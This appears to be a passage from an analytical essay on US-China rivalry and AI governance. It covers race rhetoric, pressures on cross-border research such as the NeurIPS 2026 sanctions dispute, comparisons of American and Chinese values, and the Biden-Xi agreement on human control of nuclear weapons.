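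RAND's survey may help explain why the framing works on some people. Respondents who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND concluded that fear of a Chinese lead comes from attitudes to China in general. If so, frightening or reassuring people about AI would do little to change that fear.

### Accusations of helping China

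Public opinion seems to leave politicians some room to support a slowdown, but they also have to consider what their opponents will say about them. After Senator Bernie Sanders's discussion with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", as Transformer reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

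The September call for a slowdown drew similar replies. Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) argued that global pacing would mean giving up the American edge. It endorsed a comparison between Amodei and Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. President Truman called Oppenheimer a "crybaby scientist".

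At least one critic who mentioned China did more than question Amodei's loyalty. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would hold back American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and lead developers abroad to build on Chinese ones instead. Leavy noted that people had downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Supporters of pacing could answer this argument by exempting weaker open models, but they can do little about an accusation that they are serving a foreign power.

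Some of the most hostile replies did not depend on rivalry with China, so opponents of regulation could still make them if that rivalry ended. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from newer competitors and of presenting a fear of lawsuits as altruism. Trump called the warnings a hoax.

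The accusation may do more damage by changing what advocates propose. Advocates called soft on China have a reason to pair every offer of cooperation with a show of toughness. Amodei's plan pairs the two, though his critics did not force him to include chip controls, which he had supported for years. But an American politician who wanted to offer China better terms would have to expect headlines like Leavy's.

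### How American words reach Beijing

American speeches can also narrow the range of policies that are politically possible in China. The complaint that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about Washington's AI Action Plan fits Putnam's model well. A Chinese official who recommends restraint must explain why China should hold back while its rival announces a race for global dominance. The announcement weakens that official's case even if American laboratories do nothing differently.

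Experiments support the general mechanism. Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong and colleagues ran parallel surveys in China and the United States and found that both publics reason in ways that can drive a security dilemma. They also found that asking people to imagine the other side's perspective, a popular remedy, is less effective than scholars had thought and can backfire when people feel that the other country threatens their identity or goals. An American who tries to see the AI race from China's perspective may become more alarmed.

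Nationalist language can influence experts too. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* describes a survey of foreign-policy analysts from across the Indo-Pacific who considered a hypothetical crisis with China. At first the crisis took place behind closed doors, and American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When the researchers added Chinese public opinion to the scenario, American, British and Australian analysts were especially likely to conclude that China was more determined than they had thought, as Fearon's theory predicts. But Chinese publicity more often pushed analysts towards firmness than towards compromise, so nationalist language signalled resolve without helping to win concessions.

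Still, Chinese warnings about AI continued after the Action Plan, from *Qiushi* and from Xi. The Shanghai complaint doesn't show that the plan changed any Chinese policy.

### Race talk followed by real talks

Leaders have repeatedly used the language of a race and then negotiated. Biden's administration used it before his 2024 agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons, and Trump received Xi in Washington ten days after dismissing the slowdown. In Bessent's case, the Wall Street Journal reported within about a week of the attacks on the Sanders discussion that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks with him in the lead, and he held them in September.

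These cases rule out the critics' strongest claim, that nationalist language makes cooperation politically impossible. They fit the research on hawks and on bluster, since a president known for toughness can meet a rival without looking weak, and meeting one does not break a vague promise to win. American voters also had little basis for accusing Trump of giving anything away, because the two governments promised so little.

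A binding slowdown would be a harder test because each leader would have to explain a visible sacrifice. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators can block it even if most of the public approves. Those senators would pay more attention to their own party's voters than to national opinion, and MAGA voters, who split evenly between safety and speed, would strongly influence some of them. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president could cancel it, and Beijing would know that when deciding how much to concede.

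## How rivalry affects researchers and academic debate

Any agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would need scientists from both countries who could judge what a model can do and design ways to catch cheating. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. National rivalry has made this collaboration harder and riskier, through laws and the fear of them.

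### Visas, grants and caution

In August 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in Bremen, Germany. Chinese authors had submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total. 669 people from China had registered, but far fewer seemed to attend. An Bo, a senior member of the programme committee, blamed much of the shortfall on strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

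Visa refusals do not always come from rivalry. *Researchers Blocked at the Border* recounts how Canada held back more than 100 researchers bound for a conference in Montreal and later blocked some African researchers. Canada is not competing with African countries over AI. Travel warnings are more clearly political. Chinese AI leaders have reportedly been warned not to visit the United States, and some Americans hesitate to visit China. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Ren Mengye of New York University said that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

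Rivalry also affects government research funding. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports that Britain's national grants agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 but only £400,000 in 2022. *It won't take long until it's my turn*, from AAJA Voices, reports that the US National Science Foundation suspended 24 grants and ended 16 others between 2019 and October 2023 after investigating researchers' foreign affiliations, most of them Chinese. Forty grants are few for such a large agency, but scientists who hear of a colleague losing one may decide that a Chinese co-author is not worth the risk. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China, "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side." He is careful with Chinese colleagues even though all his research is public.

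### The China Initiative

Much of this caution dates from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to find and prosecute theft of trade secrets for China, including in universities. CSIS accepts that such theft was already a concern. But many cases involved lesser matters, such as failing to disclose Chinese funding, and several prominent ones failed in court. Many Asian Americans thought the programme singled out scholars of Chinese origin, and the department ended it in early 2022.

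Economists have tried to measure the damage by comparing scientists exposed to the new pressure with similar scientists who were not. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compares two groups of scientists in China, about 41,000 people in all: those who had relied on American co-authors before the initiative and those who had relied on Europeans. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as growth in Chinese research budgets, drops out of the comparison. The paper found that the initiative harmed Chinese research.

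This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it cannot separate the effect of the prosecutions from that of other American measures of the same years, such as tighter visas. European governments were also becoming warier of China, which would make the measured effect too small. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to study the wider tension between the United States and China. According to Lim (2024), *Washington’s scrutiny of Chinese and Chinese American scientists is hurting their productivity*.

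*In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two per cent felt unsafe, and 86 per cent found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier. The survey had no comparison group, and the pandemic had also disrupted recruitment. Lo reports in *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions* that at least that many moved to Chinese institutions in a single year, though the number returning had been rising for years. These studies cover science in general, so the effect on AI researchers may have been larger or smaller.

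### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important meetings in AI. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. But the foundation that runs the conference is in California, so it has to obey American sanctions law.

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that ruled out papers from institutions under American sanctions. It linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. This wider rule would have excluded Huawei and the AI company SenseTime, among others.

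Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation, a professional association, urged researchers to disengage from the conference unless the sanctions rule changed, and that senior researchers resigned from their roles there. The rule also angered people outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a sanctioned institution, refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

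On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of technology professionals, stopped accepting funding applications to attend NeurIPS. It accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The organisers soon reversed the policy. Baptista reported for Reuters that the restrictions would again apply only to a narrower list, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers.

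If that explanation is right, the US government never required the wider ban, and organisers who faced several overlapping lists and serious legal penalties excluded more people than they had to. The speed of the reversal suggests that Chinese institutions have bargaining power at a conference that depends on their papers.

The dispute began with an American mistake, but the reversal did not end it. CAST, a Chinese organisation, still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. One Chinese researcher told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

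The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and its organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Chinese authors sent thousands of papers to IJCAI even after the China Computer Federation downgraded that conference from its A list to its B list, apparently for reasons unrelated to sanctions. This suggests that official disapproval may have limited effect, although refusing to count a paper at all is a stronger penalty than a downgrade.

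### Joint papers and their share of the field

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined co-authorship of AI papers across 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe a peak in international collaboration from 2017 to 2021 and a "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. Marina Zhang told The Wire China that AI collaboration between the US and China peaked in 2019, and that joint papers have since made up a shrinking share of publications.

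A shrinking share does not have to mean fewer joint papers. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026), who studies science policy at Ohio State University, gives rounded counts for all Chinese science that show why:

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Papers with authors in China only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Papers with foreign co-authors | 140,000 | 230,000 |
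| Share with foreign co-authors | 23% | 18% |

The number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose by almost two thirds, but their share of Chinese output fell because purely Chinese research grew faster. The same thing happened in AI. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which uses almost 500,000 AI papers published up to 2021, finds that American papers became more likely to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers became slightly less likely to have an American one after 2017. This is because the number of joint papers grew faster than American output but more slowly than Chinese output.

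The volume of US-China research collaboration has also fallen since 2019, according to ASPI's figures, which cover 74 technologies. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter in 2025. In AI, the number of joint US-China papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only about 2 per cent in 2021, according to Stanford figures quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Stanford HAI observed that the 2021 number was still slightly below the 2019 peak.

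ASPI believes security policies are having an effect. Wagner doubts they are affecting the research they target, because computer science and engineering, which have obvious military uses, lost less international collaboration than psychology and nursing. Both could be right, because Wagner counts partners from every country. If Chinese engineers replaced American collaborators with Pakistani or Saudi ones, ASPI's figures would show a loss but Wagner's would barely change.

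Politics cannot explain the whole decline in international co-authorship. Li and colleagues examined 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences and suspect that worsening relations reduced international work in machine learning. By 2020–24, only 5 per cent of co-author pairs in machine learning worked in different countries. But in most branches of AI this share peaked in 2010–14, well before the China Initiative, and larger teams can lower it without any loss of contact. For example, a paper by ten researchers in China and one in the United States is international, but only 10 of its 55 pairs work in different countries.

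Research ties with China have weakened but continue. In July 2025 China was still the leading AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China* (2025) reported that China's share of British AI collaborations had grown from 18 per cent in 2018 to 24 per cent.

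Chinese-born researchers also remain important to American AI. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes an enduring American strength "built on Chinese talent". But the professor who spoke to The Wire China now finds hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Researchers who settled in America years ago may stay while fewer students follow them. The full loss would then appear only when the older generation retires.

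### Security limits and safety research

Some of the reasons for restricting research are good. In 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Australian universities were working with the Chinese military, often through institutions that looked civilian and sometimes with Australian public money. Facial recognition used to unlock phones can also help police track dissidents. Co-authorship data cannot be used to measure how much theft or military use the restrictions prevented, since they leave out secret research and partnerships that never began because of fear.

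A rule based only on an author's employer can fail to keep discoveries from a rival. Rejecting a Huawei paper would deny the company prestige and reviewers' advice, but it would not keep any American discovery from Huawei. It would also make it harder for Americans to learn about Huawei's results, even if the paper were about preventing accidents.

Bucknall and colleagues recommend judging cooperation between rivals by the kind of safety research involved. They worry that joint work could make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or let a partner hide a flaw in shared software. For example, one common safety technique, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also makes the model more useful. Tests of whether AI can help someone build biological weapons may expose dangerous knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues consider rivals better suited to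 working together on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check that another party is keeping an agreement.

Governments could therefore exempt published work on verification while still restricting weapons tests and access to unreleased models. The US Treasury set a precedent for exempting scholarship in 2004, when it reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba. An exemption for verification work would help researchers who already collaborate across borders. Chinese scientists have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, though Americans write most of these papers without foreign partners.

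### National victory in academic writing

No one seems to have systematically counted how often papers on AI governance treat one country's victory as the goal, but examples are easy to find, even in work that only tallies publications. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China produced 35.91 per cent of AI publications in 2025 and the United States 12.01 per cent, and calls this Chinese "dominance", although publishing many papers does not give a country power over anyone. ASPI goes further and wants its data to help reinforce "allied leadership".

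Other scholars reject this way of writing. McInerney criticizes its racial assumptions, and *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) disputes the idea of a single AI arms race, describing instead several overlapping competitions in areas such as nuclear deterrence and cyber warfare. Zhang and colleagues, who work in Australia and China, want governments to support "bridge" nations that can keep the two research networks connected.

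Chinese writing is just as varied. The academic who called the contest a "knockout game" in July 2026 wanted China to win it. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, called for independence, which does not require anyone else to lose. Wu responded to the sanctions dispute by asking for a more equal system of academic evaluation and said, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

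Chinese computer scientists may also be avoiding words that might raise suspicion abroad. Wagner compared abstracts from 2014–17 and 2019–23 and found that "jamming" became about half as common in papers from China while its use grew rapidly worldwide. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample. Wagner interprets this as scientists adapting to political pressure. But "face recognition" declined no faster in China than elsewhere, and "drone" became seven times as common, so the scientists were not avoiding every sensitive subject. The sample was small, and Wagner calls the results preliminary.

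No one appears to have measured how much English-language work on AI governance uses Chinese sources either. The nearest evidence concerns AI research as a whole. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares co-authorship and citations with what chance would produce, and finds that the United States and China have long diverged on both. Language is a further difficulty for governance scholars, because many of the laws and plans they need to understand are in Chinese. Years ago, *The AI Community Splinters* called for more papers on AI governance to be translated. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has since produced a shared glossary of AI terms, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Two scholars can use a glossary to see that they mean different things by "safety", but they may still disagree about what AI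 should protect.

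## Whether values differ, and whether cooperation needs them to be shared

Disagreement over what AI should protect may go deeper than vocabulary. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the US State Department's director of policy planning, described the contest with China as "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". She also called China the first great-power competitor of the United States that was "not Caucasian", which overlooked Japan. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) quote her in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* as an example of the rhetoric that feeds mistrust. But a pessimist about cooperation can make a serious argument out of the same thought:

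1. Cooperation lasts only if both sides follow common norms.
2. Common norms require common values.
3. The United States and China have different values.
4. Their cooperation on AI will therefore fail.

The conclusion follows from the first three claims, so an optimist has to reject one of them. The need for common norms is hard to deny. Two governments can share a single warning without a settled rule, but neither will hold back its developers for years unless it expects the other to do the same. The argument therefore depends on whether values differ and whether common norms require common values.

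### What the documents have in common

In an early attempt to find out whether the world agreed on AI ethics, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles from governments, companies and other bodies and counted how many mentioned each value. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in only 6. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and how to put it into practice.

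The survey is a poor guide to China. Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), and none of the 84 came from a Chinese institution. But the Beijing AI Principles, which appeared in the same year as the survey, use much of the same language, calling for AI to respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights".

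Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared the two countries directly. Researchers fluent in both languages read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They then graded how closely the two sides agreed:

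| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Bias; opaque models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; poor performance in unfamiliar conditions | Audits; licensing; watermarks; model tests; simulated attacks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

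The two countries agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. This complicates efforts to avoid a race, because outsiders need risk assessments and disclosure to tell whether a developer is cutting corners.

The comparison is also dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Vice President Vance later declared that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". A different party had won an election, but Americans' moral beliefs can hardly have changed much in the meantime.

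*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds that American, European and Chinese frameworks share some common ground on transparency, safety and fairness but rank their priorities differently. American and European frameworks tend to put individual rights first, while Chinese ones give more weight to the interests of society and to economic competitiveness. However, Trump's AI Action Plan now also emphasizes competitiveness.

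There is less evidence about experts. The largest recent survey of specialists in AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 272 eligible participants, but only 17 of the 211 whose region it lists were from Asia. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a collection of public statements by leaders in both countries, some of whom feared an intelligence explosion or a loss of control over AI. The collection can show that these fears exist in both countries, but not how common they are.

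### What people in different countries want

The best-known comparison of ordinary people's moral judgements about machines is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to its website saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose whom it should kill. The car might, for example, stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill its young passengers. The site gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

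Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster was mostly Latin American. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young, which Awad and colleagues connect with respect for elders.

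These clusters are weaker evidence of a clash of values than they appear. The method compared the strength of each country's preferences with the average, so it could separate two countries where participants favoured saving the young if the preference was stronger in one. Participants were also self-selected, and people who enjoy online moral puzzles may not be representative of their countries.

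The website's design also mattered, because users could not refuse to rank human lives. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked British and American participants similar questions. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so. Indonesians might answer differently, but the result suggests that a forced choice can make people appear to hold values they would reject if asked directly.

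More recent surveys find a wide gap between Chinese and American attitudes to AI. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports that 54 per cent of Chinese respondents embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm.

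Much of this gap may reflect different expectations of AI rather than different values. Chinese respondents in the survey Semafor describes were also more likely to believe that AI could help with poverty, mental health and climate change. An American who doubts this may care about poverty just as much. Optimism about AI doesn't make people hostile to rules, either. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

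General values seem to explain only part of what people think about AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups by their general values, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups. In every country, optimism about science and technology in general was among the best predictors of a favourable view.

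### Governments and peoples

Writers who contrast "American values" with "Chinese values" often take their evidence from government policy, which can mislead. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese and American respondents both preferred rules made by governments to rules made by technology companies. On that question, Americans were closer to the Chinese public than to their own government. Lundgren and Tallberg judged the US government's market-led approach the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

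Official texts are also doubtful evidence of values because governments like to present their interests as principles, as Carr and Morgenthau would have recognised. Governments can also change position quickly. An essay by China Focus says the American and Chinese governments have moved further apart on AI governance than at any time in a decade, and blames largely political decisions such as the AI Action Plan. According to China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*, ordinary Chinese people rank technological innovation among both the greatest threats and the greatest mutual interests in the relationship with the United States.

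Public opinion does not settle the matter, though, because governments sign the agreements, and a Chinese citizen who wants more protection from official surveillance cannot vote on it. The differences between the two states' political systems remain, however much their citizens have in common.

### One word, several meanings

Documents that use the same word can still disagree about what to do, and fairness is a fairly mild example. American and Chinese texts both warn against discrimination by race, sex and religion, but the Chinese developer Baichuan admits that its models may not account fully for biases that matter outside China. People interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2026) complained more broadly that common ethical frameworks fail in other settings because they rest on one culture's assumptions about what is fair, harmful or appropriate. Countries can accept much of this variety,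 since a hiring system in Chengdu, for example, does not have to pass a test designed for Chicago.

The word "privacy" can hide a disagreement, because it can mean protection from companies or from the state. In November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security, which also runs the police, banned 100 apps that failed to meet standards for protecting user data. China and a rival government could both promise that AI developers will respect privacy without limiting what either state may learn about its citizens.

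"Safety" is the most important word for cooperation on dangerous AI. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Chinese regulators have long applied it to what people may read. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a set of tests by a state-linked institute in Beijing that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Under Biden's order, the question was instead whether AI made it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than the internet already did. A model that never prints a recipe for such a weapon might pass a test for forbidden text, even if it helps a chemist make one by solving a series of innocent-looking problems.

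This disagreement looks easier to resolve than the one over privacy. Neither government wants terrorists to have nerve gas, so experts can argue about which test works better. The institute has since renamed its category after "red lines", and Siddiqui and colleagues see the two countries' tests becoming more alike.

### Misunderstanding and mistrust

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think people underestimate how much of the mistrust between East and West comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. They cite China's social credit system, which was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud or local government corruption. Financial institutions gave most of the scores, but Western journalists and politicians often described the system as a single score by which the state rates all 1.4 billion citizens.

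Chinese and Western observers make mistakes about each other. Chinese scholars at a 2019 workshop said that their compatriots tend to judge the whole West by the United States, and so miss how differently Europeans regulate data. Language is mostly a barrier for Westerners, since Chinese researchers usually read English. Some widely quoted American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

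The paper recommends translating key documents, exchanging researchers and doing joint research on where the two sides really disagree. These measures are cheap and sensible, but the paper offers only examples, so it cannot establish how much of the mistrust comes from error. Better information can also make people more suspicious. An American who learns that China's social credit system is less sinister than the newspapers said may also learn how the Chinese authorities have used AI to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain, especially over how the individual, society and the state should relate, and how far civilian and military work should mix.

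The claim that the rivals' values differ is partly true. The differences between the two peoples are smaller than the rhetoric suggests, and the largest differences are between their political systems. If common norms require common values, these differences may be enough to prevent an agreement.

### One rule for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society of Catholics, Muslims, atheists and others who disagree about fundamental questions could be both free and stable. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same political principles for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. A Christian may support freedom of conscience because she believes God wants sincere faith, and an atheist because he believes nobody has the authority to impose a religion. Both accept the principle as right, and neither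 has to accept the other's reason.

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorized. People often agree on a decision while disagreeing about the theory behind it, or having no theory at all. One person may want to protect an endangered species because it is useful, another because it is beautiful and a third because God made it. Judges do this when they agree who should win a case and say as little as possible about the nature of justice. Rawls looked for agreement on general principles, whereas Sunstein thought people can often agree on a concrete case because they leave those principles aside.

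ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that shared norms and practical guidelines for AI may matter much more than a global set of fundamental values, and that many issues don't require common rules. For instance, countries might reasonably weigh the risks of medical AI differently. Countries do need common rules where one country's choices endanger others, as when automated weapons make a crisis move faster than people can think.

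Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, and Sunstein about people whose disputes a court can settle. Neither theory was about hostile states, and no court can make the United States or China obey. The paper cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that states can agree without settling fundamental ethical questions, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Human rights are a better precedent. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that Buddhists and Western liberals can support the same rights despite very different ideas of what a person is.

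### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary repeated the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

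The published sentence gives no reason for the rule, and people could support it for very different reasons. An American democrat might say that an elected president should answer for a decision that could kill millions. A Chinese official might say that the Communist Party must always command the army. A general in either country might distrust software that could mistake a flock of birds for a missile. Both governments can accept the rule without agreeing on the reason for it, as Sunstein's idea would predict.

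A pessimist can reply that the two leaders did share values, because both valued survival and control over their own forces. But this reply weakens the pessimist's original argument. If wanting to survive counts as a common value, then the United States and China have enough common values for at least some rules about dangerous AI. If it is only a common interest, then a common norm can rest on something other than values. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had criticised Amodei's September essay, treats common interests as sufficient. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, she argues that cooperation serves both countries, and lists tests, expert dialogues and incident channels that would not require them to agree about democracy.

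The statement is still an easy success, because neither leader gave up anything he was known to want. Sullivan said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand its weapons to AI, and called it "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement also does not define human control. An officer who has four minutes to approve a launch that a machine recommends makes the decision but may not be in control of it. The two governments could discover in a crisis that they disagree about what human control requires.

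### Surveillance and political speech

Two countries can support the same rule for different reasons, but only if there is a rule both can accept. Suppose a treaty banned governments from using AI to identify and punish their peaceful critics. An American could support it because it protects individual rights. The Chinese Communist Party could not find a reason of its own to support it, because the treaty would forbid something the party considers necessary to stay in power. A rule requiring developers everywhere to stop chatbots from undermining public order would appeal to Chinese regulators but probably violate the American constitution.

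Diplomats can usually find wording that hides such a gap. Both governments might promise to use AI "in accordance with law and with respect for human rights" and then carry on as before. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong raised this concern in 2009, objecting that shared norms with different justifications may become too thin to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues agree that an agreement that thin would be worrying, and they also reject using a show of pragmatism to press one culture's values on another.

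The American and Chinese governments can disagree about censorship and still agree on how to report a runaway AI agent, because Beijing's treatment of its critics, however bad, does not make an American laboratory's model harder to control. Keeping the two subjects separate will be harder if a safety rule requires the kind of openness that an authoritarian state avoids, or if one side thinks, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner do, that the other's political system is itself the danger.

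### Whether such agreements last

The pessimist's best reply is that agreement without shared values can be reached but will not last. Rawls gives this some support. He contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each party keeps only while it suits them, which he illustrated with a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Such states will break the treaty when conditions change in their favour. Hitler and Stalin promised not to attack each other in August 1939, despite having few values in common, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

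In his account of the Lima meeting, Sullivan listed AI, climate and drug enforcement among the subjects on which American and Chinese interests align. But interests can stop aligning, and if planners in either country came to believe that only an automated system could respond to a surprise attack in time, that country would lose its main reason for the nuclear rule.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm is stronger when several philosophies support it. This is plausible for a norm with many supporters, such as the ban on slavery, which would survive if one religion stopped supporting it. It is less convincing for a bargain between two powers, which would end if either side lost its reasons for keeping it.

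Shared values don't guarantee cooperation either. The Soviet Union and Communist China signed an alliance in 1950 on the basis of a common ideology, and by 1969 their soldiers were fighting each other on the Ussuri river. Rawls also thought that people who accept a truce out of necessity could come to believe in its terms. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated one another mainly because neither could win, and their descendants came to believe in toleration. If keeping a rule for a long time can lead people to share values, it makes little sense to require shared values before the rule begins.

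Historians could test the pessimist's claim by comparing agreements between governments that share a political system with agreements between governments that do not. The agreements would need to cover similar subjects, with similar incentives to cheat and similar inspections. If those between governments with different systems broke down much sooner, values would matter in their own right. If the difference disappeared once incentives and inspections were equal, negotiators should worry about those instead. The comparison would need care, because rivals may sign only the agreements they expect to keep.

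For AI, the strongest evidence that a government values a rule would be that it kept the rule after it became a military disadvantage, for example by rejecting a launch system that its own generals wanted. It would also help to know whether officers and officials defend the rule in their own manuals as right in itself or only as something the other side has to match. The idea of human control has lasted beyond Biden's presidency, since Trump and Xi reportedly issued a statement on humans in military decisions in November 2026. But neither country is publicly known to have had to give up a weapon for it.

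## What has built common rules between rivals, and what is being tried for AI

In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Military leaders in Washington and Moscow had pressed for more testing, and the two governments still disagreed about almost everything else. Diplomats and scientists had spent years on conciliatory gestures, private meetings, small technical bargains and ways to detect cheating. People are now trying all four approaches for AI.

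### Words backed by acts

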